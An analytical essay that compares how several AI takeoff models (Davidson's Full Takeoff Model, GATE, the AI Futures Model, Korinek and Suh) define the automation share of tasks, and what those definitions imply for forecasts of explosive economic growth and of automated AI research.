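Economic output doesn't depend on how anyone counts tasks. Two people who apply different definitions to the same finished simulation may disagree about when automation reaches 20 percent, but they will find the same growth year, the first year in which output grows faster than a stated rate. The definition matters for growth only when someone uses an automation share to calculate output. That calculation should use the fraction of work that AI is actually doing, with each task weighted by its contribution to output.

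### A simple growth formula

The *Takeoff speeds report* starts from a standard formula for output, known as Cobb-Douglas, and adds AI to it:

Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1−f)) × C^(0.5f)

Y is yearly world output, K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, L is human labour, C is the effective compute that runs AI in the economy, and f is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI does. For any f, the exponents on L and C add up to 0.5, the share of output that Davidson assumes for cognitive work.

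Taking growth rates, with f held constant, gives

g(Y) = 0.5 × g(K) + 0.5(1−f) × g(L) + 0.5f × g(C)

AI therefore contributes 0.5 × f × g(C) to growth, where f is the automation share and g(C) is the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100 percent a year, as the *Takeoff speeds report* assumes, each percentage point of automation adds half a percentage point of growth. When f reaches 60 percent, AI adds 30 percentage points, which Davidson calls explosive growth.

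This threshold depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grew by 200 percent a year, f = 0.3 would be enough, but at 50 percent a year even full automation would add only 25 percentage points. In the ten-task example, effective compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year, or about 115 percent, which would lower the threshold to 52 percent.

The formula also leaves out the growth that comes from f itself rising. When AI takes over a task and does more of it than people did, output rises by an extra

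0.5 × (increase in f) × ln(AI's output per automated task / people's output per remaining task)

If AI only matches people, the logarithm is zero, so there is no extra growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026) similarly find, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, that switching to machines adds nothing to productivity if firms switch exactly when the costs are equal. But if AI does 100 times as much as people per task and f rises by 10 points in a year, the extra growth is 0.5 × 0.1 × 4.6, or 23 points. Growth could then pass 30 percent long before f reaches 60 percent. The next calculations still use the 60 percent threshold, so that only the definition of the share varies.

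### Why a task count or a capability share is an error

The exponent on C determines how strongly output responds to more compute. At f = 0.6, 1 percent more compute raises output by 0.3 percent. Unlike the starting point for takeoff, which we can choose, this response is a fact about the economy.

Suppose AI could do 60 percent of cognitive work but companies use it for only 10 percent. Someone who enters 0.6 as the automation share will predict that AI adds 30 percentage points to growth, when it adds 5. Economic statistics will show that the prediction was wrong, so they can't defend it as the result of a different definition.

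Counting tasks without weighting them causes the same kind of error. If AI does 60 percent of the tasks on a list but those tasks account for 30 percent of the value of cognitive work, the exponent should use 0.3. Weighting tasks by wages works to the extent that pay reflects what the work adds to output.

The ten-task example shows how many years are at stake. This table gives the year in which AI is doing at least 60 percent of the work, for each pattern of pay and each pattern of adoption delay:

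| Pattern of pay | No delay | Three-year delay | Falling delay | Rising delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay for every task | year 7 | year 10 | year 10 | year 10.5 |
| Low-paid tasks first | year 9 | year 12 | year 11 | year 13.5 |
| High-paid tasks first | year 5 | year 8 | year 9 | year 7.5 |

A threshold of 52 percent would give the same dates, because every pattern jumps from 50 percent to at least 60 percent when AI takes over one more task.

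Each entry describes a different economy, so only one can be correct for the economy being forecast. If AI takes over low-paid tasks first and the delays fall from 5.5 years to 1, growth accelerates in year 11. A forecaster who weights all tasks equally and ignores delays will predict year 7, four years too early.

Two errors can also partly cancel each other. If AI takes over high-paid tasks first, counting tasks equally puts the predicted growth acceleration two years too late when there is no delay. Ignoring the falling delay puts it four years too early. A forecaster who makes both mistakes predicts year 7, but the correct answer is year 9.

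### When partial credit is correct

With equal weights and no delay, giving credit for partly automated tasks moves the predicted growth acceleration from year 7 to year 5.5. By then AI can do all of the first four tasks, seven eighths of the fifth, five eighths of the sixth, three eighths of the seventh and one eighth of the eighth. The four partly automated tasks add up to two whole ones, so the automation share is six of the ten tasks, or 60 percent.

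Whether year 5.5 is correct depends on what companies do with the unfinished tasks. Suppose preparing a contract is half research and half drafting by value. If AI does the research and the lawyers spend their time drafting, AI is doing half of the task. Counting the research as a separate, fully automated task gives the same exponent as counting the whole task as half automated.

The formula should therefore give partial credit for a task only if AI does part of it in practice, people are free to work on the rest, and the credit equals that part's share of the task's value. A checklist score of 65 percent doesn't meet the last condition. If companies can't use AI for any of the four unfinished tasks, f is still 40 percent in year 5.5, and AI adds 20 points of growth instead of 30.

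### Bottlenecks from the remaining tasks

The Cobb-Douglas formula is too generous to AI, because it has no upper limit. With even 20 percent of tasks automated, enough compute could raise output to any level. The three production functions in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* instead let scarce tasks hold back the whole economy. A simplified version without capital combines the amounts done of each task, written x, as follows:

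Y = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for the substitution parameter ρ is −0.5. Each x^ρ is then 1/√x, so a scarce task adds a lot to the average and an abundant one adds almost nothing.

Suppose people start by doing one unit of every task, which makes Y equal to 1. AI then takes over a fraction f of the tasks, and everyone works on the rest. Each remaining task now gets 1/(1−f) units of work.

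The smallest possible increase comes when AI does only as much of each task as people now do. Every x is 1/(1−f), so output is

Y = 1/(1−f)

The largest comes when AI does an unlimited amount. The automated tasks then add zero to the average, and only the remaining fraction 1−f counts:

Y = [(1−f) × (1/(1−f))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = (1−f)^(1/ρ − 1)

With ρ = −0.5 the exponent is −3, so output is 1/(1−f)^3.

### Limits from physical capital

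In the FTM, buildings and machines do a fixed part of the work, which neither people nor AI can take over. However good the architect, a house still needs bricks and a crane. If this part accounts for half of output and the amount of capital doesn't change, multiplying cognitive output by m gives

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × m^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As m grows without limit, output approaches 0.5^(−2) = 4 times its original level. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the same figure for an economy in which capital and technology stay fixed. In his summary of the work, Davidson makes a "wild guess" that the limit is about 6. The formula gives 6 if capital accounts for about 41 percent of output instead of half.

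The table compares the increases with and without this limit.

| Cognitive tasks automated | Smallest increase, no capital | Largest increase, no capital | Smallest increase, fixed capital | Largest increase, fixed capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times | 1.11 times | 1.36 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times | 1.37 times | 2.18 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times | 1.78 times | 3.16 times |

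Using the wrong share can also cause large errors here. In year 6 of the ten-task example, AI can do 50 percent of the tasks by count. If it takes over low-paid tasks first, those tasks account for only 28 percent of pay. Without capital, output can then increase by a factor of at most 2.7, not the factor of 8 that the count would imply.

The limit of 4 depends heavily on ρ. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Young that corresponds to a ρ between −1 and −1.5 for capital and labour. If the same values applied to machines and cognitive work, unlimited AI would multiply output by only 1.6 to 2 with capital fixed.

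Capital doesn't stay fixed for long in the FTM. Higher output leads to more investment, so capital grows faster as AI spreads. Eventually cognitive work becomes so abundant that adding more hardly raises output, and investment levels off too. Growth picks up again once general technology has advanced far enough, but this takes many decades because the model takes the rate of general technological progress as given. Davidson thinks that is unrealistically slow. He expects billions of AIs to design robot factories that can reproduce themselves in a year.

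Researchers disagree about how quickly people could build those factories. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, separate a physical sector from an intelligence sector because AI can expand at the speed of computing while machines and workers can't. *GATE* (2025), a later model of AI automation, adds costs for quickly expanding compute and other capital.

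### With bottlenecks, the speed of automation matters most

Bottlenecks change which number a forecaster should watch. Suppose AI has automated half of all cognitive tasks and does 100 times as much of each as people do of each remaining task. If compute grows at 100 percent a year, the simple formula gives 25 percentage points of added growth from AI. With bottlenecks and fixed capital, extra compute for the tasks already automated adds only about 2.5 points, because those tasks are no longer scarce.

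Most of the growth then has to come from automating new tasks. If AI keeps doing 100 times as much per task and capital stays fixed, every further 10 percentage points of automation raise output by 13 to 16 percent. This holds anywhere between 0 and 90 percent automation. For AI alone to produce a given rate of growth, the share has to rise by roughly these amounts:

| Growth of output | Rise in the automation share |
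|---|---|
| 5% a year | 3.5 points a year |
| 20% a year | 13 points a year |
| 30% a year | 19 points a year |

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, the share rises from 20 to 100 percent in 5 years, an average of 16 percentage points a year. That is close to the pace needed for 30 percent growth even without any new capital.

The share still has to be weighted by output and count only work that AI is doing. If it rises 19 points a year only because researchers keep finding more work AI could do, output won't change.

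Adoption delays also have a different effect in this version. In the simple formula, falling delays postpone the growth year from year 7 to year 10. Here, they lead to 30 percent growth that would not occur without them. In the ten-task example with equal weights and no delay, the automation share rises by at most 10 percentage points a year, so growth stays around 15 percent and never passes 30. With falling delays, AI starts late but then spreads quickly. It comes into use on the first task in year 5.5 and on the second in year 7, which is too slow for 30 percent growth. The share then rises from 20 percent in year 8 to 40 percent in year 9, and output grows by 34 percent over that year, passing 30 percent for the first time.

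Growing capital would raise all of these rates, so the example doesn't rule out 30 percent growth under slow automation. But it shows that knowing the automation share is 60 percent is little help in predicting growth unless we also know how long ago the share was 40 percent.

The FTM also leaves out the growth that would come from AI speeding up research on anything other than chips and AI software. Davidson expects this to matter less at first than AI's direct effect on production. Doubling the inputs to production doubles output immediately, but doubling the inputs to research makes technology improve faster, and those gains take years to build up.

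### Measures of acceleration

Forecasters can measure when growth accelerates in several ways, none of which requires a definition of automation. They can give the date when growth passes a single threshold, such as 30 percent a year, or the time it takes to rise from 5 to 20 percent. Davidson chose 5 percent because it is clearly above the recent rate of about 3 percent, provided the world isn't just recovering from a war or disaster. By his count, annual growth last exceeded 5 percent in 2006, and the five-year average last did so in 1974. He expects people to struggle to keep up with events when growth reaches 20 percent.

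As with takeoff time, a uniform adoption delay would leave this duration about the same but move the growth year. Delays that shrink over time would shorten the duration.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means average growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year means growth of 100 percent.

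The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the FTM's answer for two sets of simulations, which differ in how much effective compute AI needs to do every cognitive task:

| Median requirement for full automation | Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | Eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|
| about 1e36 FLOP | 74% | 47% |
| about 1e31 FLOP | 49% | 32% |

At the higher requirement, the model usually passes Christiano's test but fails the eight-year version slightly more than half the time. A forecaster could therefore call the same simulations mostly slow or mostly fast, depending on which pair of doublings they chose. Lower requirements make takeoff faster on both measures.

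One can also divide each doubling time by the next. A fall from eight years to two gives a ratio of 4, which Davidson calls fast. He calls ratios of 2 or less slow. None of the five doublings of world output since 1913 had a ratio as high as 2, and the four between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3. Davidson expects a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the transition to advanced AI, and he puts the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20 percent.

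Ratios don't need a start or end point, but they are harder to picture than a date. The main weakness of all these measures is that output responds late. If regulation or a shortage of equipment keeps AI out of the economy, growth could look normal while AI becomes able to do nearly everything, including dangerous things.

### Why past automation didn't cause an explosion

Machines have taken over more than 70 percent of the tasks people did in 1700, and growth has not exploded. This looks like a counterexample to the claim that 60 percent automation is enough for explosive growth.

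The simple formula explains most of this, because it multiplies the automation share by the growth rate of whatever does the automated work. If machines did 70 percent of the tasks and their input grew by 3 percent a year, they would add 0.5 × 0.7 × 3, or about 1 percentage point, to annual growth. With the same share, effective compute growing at 100 percent a year would add 35 points.

The version with bottlenecks quantifies Davidson's reply that the speed of automation matters more than the total. Seventy points of automation spread over 300 years is less than a quarter of a point a year. With every 10 points raising output by 15 percent, that adds only about a third of a percent a year.

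Jones and Tonetti's figures support the view that past automation was important but slow. They estimate that US productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but the machines they already used had kept improving. Machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers did, but the benefit depended on firms continuing to move tasks to them. The evidence for these numbers is weak because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

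Their results also lend the objection some support. When they project the historical pattern forward, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If they assume instead that the whole economy will automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In both cases automation speeds up research, which speeds up automation. But the explosion begins only when machines take over the last tasks that hold back production, not at an intermediate share such as 20 or 60 percent.

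The disagreement with Davidson is therefore mostly about pace. In both models, the tasks that remain to be automated limit growth. The FTM predicts faster growth because its automation share rises from 20 to 100 percent in a few years, and because the effective compute available for AI grows far faster than machines have improved in the past. If Davidson is wrong about either, the experience of the last 300 years is a better guide than his growth forecasts.

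### Checking an automation share against growth

Forecasters can also use growth figures to check a claimed automation share. If effective compute grows at 100 percent a year, the simple formula predicts that using AI for 20 percent of cognitive work would add 10 percentage points to growth. If the reported share is 20 percent but growth stays near 3 percent, either companies are using AI for much less work than reported or bottlenecks are limiting its effect.

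Output per hour of work is a better guide to this than total output. Total output also rises when more people have jobs or when companies build data centres, whether or not AI later does any work in them.

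## Do later models define the share in the same way?

Later models keep Davidson's idea of a share that rises with computing power, but the share covers different work in each, so fifty percent automation means different things. It covers all labour in the economy in *GATE*, but only coding at an AI company in the AI Futures Model. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) count the small mental steps that make up a job.

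### GATE's automation rule

Epoch AI and its co-authors published *GATE* in March 2025. It models the economy as a fixed continuum of tasks. Each task starts with the same amount of labour and counts equally in output. The FTM's share leaves out physical labour, but GATE doesn't distinguish cognitive from manual work. GATE's endpoint is AI that can do essentially every task in the economy.

The rule linking effective compute C to the automated fraction f has three parameters: the starting share f₀, the effective compute T needed for full automation, and a gap Δ in OOMs. Until C reaches T/10^Δ, the share stays at f₀. From there to T it is

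f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + Δ) / Δ

and above T it is 1. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, so every order of magnitude adds the same number of percentage points. If f₀ is close to zero and Δ is 4, each adds 25. On the FTM's best-guess curve, an OOM adds 9 points near the bottom and 22 near the top.

GATE takes the idea of the gap from Davidson but measures it from a different place. His gap runs from 20 to 100 percent, while GATE's runs from f₀ to 100 percent. The distance from 20 to 100 percent in GATE is

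Δ × 0.8 / (1 − f₀)

when f₀ is below 20 percent. With f₀ near zero, a Δ of 4 leaves only 3.2 OOMs between the two milestones. At 0.5 OOM a year, takeoff would last 6.4 years instead of 8. To reproduce Davidson's gap of 4, a user has to enter 5. The mistake is easy to make, because a footnote in the GATE paper suggests reading the start of the line as the point where AI can do 10 or 20 percent of tasks, although the formula gives f₀ there.

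To set the starting share, f₀, Epoch AI fixes the other parameters and finds the value at which the modelled economy would spend the same fraction of its output on computing as the real economy does. If companies are slow to adopt AI, they spend less on computing and f₀ comes out lower, even if AI could do far more. GATE therefore uses something close to a deployment criterion for the starting share and a capability criterion after that. The inconsistency has little effect on the 20 percent date. With Δ at 4, raising f₀ from 1 to 5 percent brings the date forward by 0.14 OOM, or about three months at 0.5 OOM a year.

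The size of the gap matters much more. If effective compute grew by 0.5 OOM a year regardless of what AI could do, widening Δ from 4 to 8 would start automation eight years earlier but wouldn't change the date of full automation. In GATE itself, as in the FTM, earlier help from AI should also bring full automation forward.

### More tasks or more AI workers

GATE separates the number of tasks that AI can do from the number of "digital workers" doing each one. For a given task,

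digital workers = computing power assigned to the task / computing power each worker needs

A digital worker needs more computing power on tasks that are hard for the current AI. When a task requires a larger training run than anyone has carried out, the model multiplies the computing power needed to run the AI by (required run / largest run)^m. Davidson suggests that a training run ten times too small might be enough if the AI runs 100 times as long, which corresponds to m = 2. Then chips that could run a million digital workers on a task that the largest training run so far is big enough for could run only 10,000 on an otherwise similar task that requires a run ten times as large. Both tasks count as automated. The model limits the extra running time, and AI can't do tasks that would need more.

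The automation share therefore limits where the model can use AI. A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker, determines how much work AI does by dividing the economy's money, chips and workers to give people the most benefit from consumption over time. In the basic version the planner knows the automation curve in advance and can invest before AI has automated anything new, so GATE has no equivalent of the FTM's wake-up at 6 percent, and counting tasks differently can't delay investment by postponing one. An optional setting makes the planner unsure of the curve and lets it learn from results, which should slow investment.

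The planner can't buy unlimited chips at today's price. If new chips arrive at a yearly rate of x times the existing stock, GATE multiplies their cost by

((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

where a and χ determine how sharply the cost rises. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 3, expanding at 10 percent a year makes chips 10 percent more expensive. At 100 percent a year they cost 2.3 times as much, and at 300 percent, 7 times. About 30 percent of the stock also wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

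These costs slow the growth of effective compute, but they aren't adoption costs. In GATE, a hospital that would need five years to reorganise its records can use AI as soon as the planner assigns it the computing power. Users can choose whether all displaced workers move to other tasks (the default) or none do. Epoch AI reports that this choice usually has a modest effect on the path of output growth.

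Automation also affects research less directly in GATE than in the FTM. In the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the level of automation enters the production functions for hardware and software research. In GATE, research depends on the money invested in it, so a higher automation share speeds up research mainly by making the economy richer.

### A share inferred from a speed-up

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, released *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* in December 2025. The model defines the automation share as the fraction of coding tasks that AI can do at a leading AI company. This share follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of effective compute and reaches 100 percent at the "automated coder" milestone.

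An automated coder is AI that, if a company had it today, could do as much coding alone as the company's human coders could do without any AI. It must do this with at most 5 percent of the company's computing power. The test compares AI alone with people alone, so people might still be better at a few coding tasks after AI passes it.

The forecasters estimate how much AI speeds up coding today and choose a curve that produces this speed-up, so they don't have to list the coding tasks or decide which ones AI can do. Like the FTM, the model treats tasks as complements, but its default value for the substitution parameter ρ is −2, which makes bottlenecks stronger than Davidson's −0.5 does.

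The output formulas from the FTM give a rough idea of the conversion. If coders move to the tasks that remain, automating a fraction f multiplies coding output by at least 1/(1−f) and, with ρ = −2, by at most 1/(1−f)^1.5. Solving for f gives the range of shares that could lie behind a speed-up U:

1 − U^(−2/3) ≤ f ≤ 1 − 1/U

The lower figure applies if AI does an unlimited amount of each automated task, and the higher figure applies if AI does only as much of each automated task as people do of each remaining one.

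| Speed-up of coding today | Implied share of coding tasks | Months until a 20-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 11 to 17% | 33 |
| 2 times | 37 to 50% | 21 |
| 4 times | 60 to 75% | 13 |

With Davidson's value of ρ, a twofold speed-up could imply a share as low as 21 percent. The same speed-up implies different shares depending on how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the work, which is hard to measure.

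Inferring the automation share from a speed-up also automatically counts partial automation. Suppose AI drafts every piece of code and a programmer corrects each draft, finishing in half the time. A binary rule would count none of the original tasks as automated, but the share inferred from the speed-up would be between a third and a half.

### When the speed-up is wrong

The last column of the table uses a forecasting rule that the group introduced in August 2026. Under this rule, the gain from AI, U − 1, doubles at regular intervals until the speed-up reaches the level expected of an automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI already made coding twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

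The evidence for today's speed-up is much less precise than this calculation. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of about 4 times. A study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also cites METR's finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Starting from 1.2 instead of 4 delays the automated coder by more than a year and a half.

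A constant exaggeration would distort the forecast less than a growing one. If staff always report twice the true gain, the doubling time is still correct and the forecast is off by one doubling, or five months. But the speed-up reported in surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the reported gain doubled about every two months. If this partly reflects growing enthusiasm, extrapolating it would make the forecast much too early. Starting from a speed-up of 2, a two-month doubling time would bring the automated coder in under nine months instead of 21. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time allows for some of this risk.

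Each speed-up also needs a baseline. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 over the older model. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, the figure to enter in the AI Futures Model would be 2.7 (1.5 × 1.8).

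The model originally predicted when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's "time horizon", rather than by using the speed-up. The time horizon is the length of coding task, measured by how long it takes people, that AI can complete at a given success rate. This method's weakness was that Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether an automated coder needed a horizon of one month or 100 years. The August version combines forecasts based on the time horizon, the speed-up and AI companies' revenue, with the most weight on the speed-up.

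Assumptions about intermediate AI can also shift the predicted dates by years. An earlier model by the same group assumed that AI halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide the square root of the final speed-up, or 5x if the final speed-up were 25x. The December 2025 model assumed such AI would be less useful and allowed for diminishing returns to research. Together, these changes delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about two years.

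In the August version, developers also have to train a new model before they can benefit from better algorithms. This is close to the delay the reviewer of Davidson's work had asked for, and it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### The forecast of November 2026

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next large change was to forecasts for a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company would rather rely on this AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.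 They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, so large an effect by November had less than a 4 percent chance.

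METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check most of the rest, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

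There is also a problem of units. A figure for the pace of progress isn't a figure for labour, and the model's automation share depends on labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute stays fixed, making software progress 1.7 times as fast requires 1.7^(1/0.55), or about 2.6, times as much labour. If the coding formula applied to all research labour, this would imply an automation share between 47 and 62 percent. Someone who mistook 1.7 for the increase in labour would infer 30 to 41 percent.

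Tadepalli's own objection lowers the implied share. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and some of the acceleration then comes from the extra experiments. Allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. Half of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 1.4, which takes about 1.9 times the labour, so the share would be at most 34 to 47 percent. METR found that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but this doesn't rule out an effect from extra experiments, because computing power for experiments is a separate input.

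Lifland and colleagues didn't rely on one way of measuring automation. Their methods gave different dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the percentage of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
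| Extrapolating staff reports of how much AI adds to their labour | mid-2028 |

The last two methods almost directly test the definition. One uses a count of tasks and the other a speed-up, and neither allows for AI accelerating its own progress. Their predictions differ by about half a year. February 2027 is probably too early. The model's dates moved later when the forecasters also required simulations to match a smaller acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026.

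Other readers of METR's report also moved their forecasts earlier, though not always as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did. He is more cautious about progress after that, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit it. But he thinks a doubling of speed mostly from extra labour rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks.

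### Tasks that AI may never reach

A curve that levels off at exactly 100 percent never reaches it. The AI Futures forecasters therefore set their S-curve to level off above 100 percent, so that it crosses 100 percent at a finite amount of compute. Korinek and Suh's central question is whether automation is ever complete.

Korinek and Suh divide work into "atomistic" tasks, which are much smaller than the entries in the O*NET database. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and interpreting a student's question. They rank these tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs to perform them, whereas the FTM ranks tasks mainly by the size of the training run. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the most complex task that machines can do rises at a steady rate, with no feedback from automation. The automation share is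 the fraction of tasks below that level.

If there is a most complex task, machines eventually reach it and automation is complete. Korinek and Suh think this is plausible because the brain's computing power is finite. Their "business as usual" scenario has no most complex task. Task complexity follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. At 5 percent a year, going from 20 to 95 percent automation takes 54 years, going from 20 to 99 percent takes 85, and automation never reaches 100 percent. On the FTM's best-guess curve, by contrast, the last 5 percent of tasks need only 0.2 OOM more effective compute than the first 95.

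The tail can also represent work that society reserves for people, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. The curve then describes deployment instead of capability, although the mathematics is the same.

The two scenarios that reach full automation do so in 20 years and 5 years. Korinek and Suh chose the task distributions to produce these numbers, which match the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. The dates are therefore assumptions, and the model predicts the effect on output and wages. Growth is about ten times as fast as in the business-as-usual scenario, and wages collapse as automation nears completion. In a further scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of others. Wages collapse there too, well before all tasks are automated, then recover once the economy has built up enough capital to make labour scarce again.

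### Which dates can be compared?

| | FTM | GATE | AI Futures Model | Korinek and Suh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is counted** | Cognitive tasks | All labour tasks | Coding tasks at a leading AI company | Atomistic tasks, mainly cognitive |
| **Weights** | 2020 pay | Equal | Effect on coding output | Frequency in the assumed distribution |
| **Partial credit** | No, but tasks are very small | No | Yes, through the measured speed-up | No, but tasks are very small |
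| **Capability or deployment** | Capability, with up to a year to adapt | Capability, except for the starting share | Speed-up from AI in use, then capability | Capability, or what society permits |
| **Starting point** | 20% | Share inferred from spending on computing | Today's speed-up | Chosen for each scenario |
| **Endpoint** | 100% of cognitive tasks | 100% of labour tasks | Automated coder, followed by milestones for research and general ability | 100%, or never |

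Davidson's best guess of 2044 for full automation and the updated range of the late 2020s or early 2030s both come from the FTM and use the same definition of automation share, so the difference is due to the inputs.

GATE's date can be compared cautiously with the updated FTM's. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE with its median parameters predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can do almost everything, in 2034. Both models estimate the requirement for full automation in the same way as Cotra, but GATE's 100 percent includes manual work. The same page gives 2040 as the FTM's original date for AGI, four years before Davidson's best guess for full automation, so it helps to check which milestone and which run of a model a date refers to.

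The arrival of the superhuman AI researcher roughly corresponds to the FTM's date for full automation of software research. AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is the nearest equivalent to the FTM's 100 percent of cognitive tasks. This AI has to meet a higher standard on each task than the FTM requires, but it may fail at a few tasks and needn't be available in large enough numbers to replace everyone. The AI Futures dates since August 2026 also assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

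The automated coder has no counterpart among the FTM's main milestones. It could arrive before or after AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks in the economy. Its mid-2028 date, forecast in April, also can't be compared directly with the 2027 date forecast in November for a superhuman AI researcher. The November forecast came later and gives an earlier date for a harder milestone, so expectations moved earlier by more than the gap between the two dates.

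Similar takeoff times can cover different periods. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 60 percent chance that going from an automated coder to superintelligence would take less than three years. The median takeoff in the FTM's Monte Carlo analysis was also about three years. But Davidson's takeoff ends when AI can do all the cognitive work that people do, while Lifland's continues until AI is far better than the best humans at virtually all of it.

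## Has AI already passed 20 percent?

In November 2026, AI could complete 41 percent of the projects in a test built from paid freelance work, but it was probably doing only a few percent of the cognitive work in the US economy. AI had therefore already passed 20 percent if automation share means the share of test projects it can complete, but was still years away if it means the share of cognitive work it actually does.

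The FTM predicted a much lower share by now. When Mitchel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked where AI stood on Davidson's scale, another user ran the model with its default settings. In that run, the share was negligible at the time and reached 1 percent only in about 2029.

The best-guess curve leads to a similar conclusion. The largest training run used 3e24 FLOP in mid-2022. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since then, it is now about 1e29, or nearly 1e30 with a generous allowance for better algorithms between 2020 and 2022. On this curve, AI can do none of the tasks until effective compute reaches 1e30, and it needs 1e32 to do 20 percent of them. Anyone who concludes that AI can already do 20 percent of cognitive tasks has to lower that requirement by two or three orders of magnitude.

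### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing what Davidson means by AI that can do a task. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a short guide to the test, describes 240 real projects from 23 freelance fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Human evaluators compare AI's version of each project with the one a professional delivered. A project counts as a success only if AI's version is at least as good, and each project has equal weight in the score.

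*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported that the best AI system completed 2.5 percent of its test projects in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the record to 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives the scores that Anthropic published on 9 November: 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On this test, AI passed 20 percent between mid-2026 and November.

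Freelance projects are easier to hand over than most work, because the client has already written down what they want and collected the files. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests, OpenAI's GDPval and APEX-Agents. They concluded that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could automate digital professions from end to end, because the tasks are too self-contained.

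Suppose the score of 41.3 percent means that AI can do that share of the work that resembles these projects, and that it can do no other work. For AI to be able to do 20 percent of all cognitive work, at least 48 percent of that work, measured by pay, would have to resemble the projects. With Opus 5.5's score, the figure would be 94 percent.

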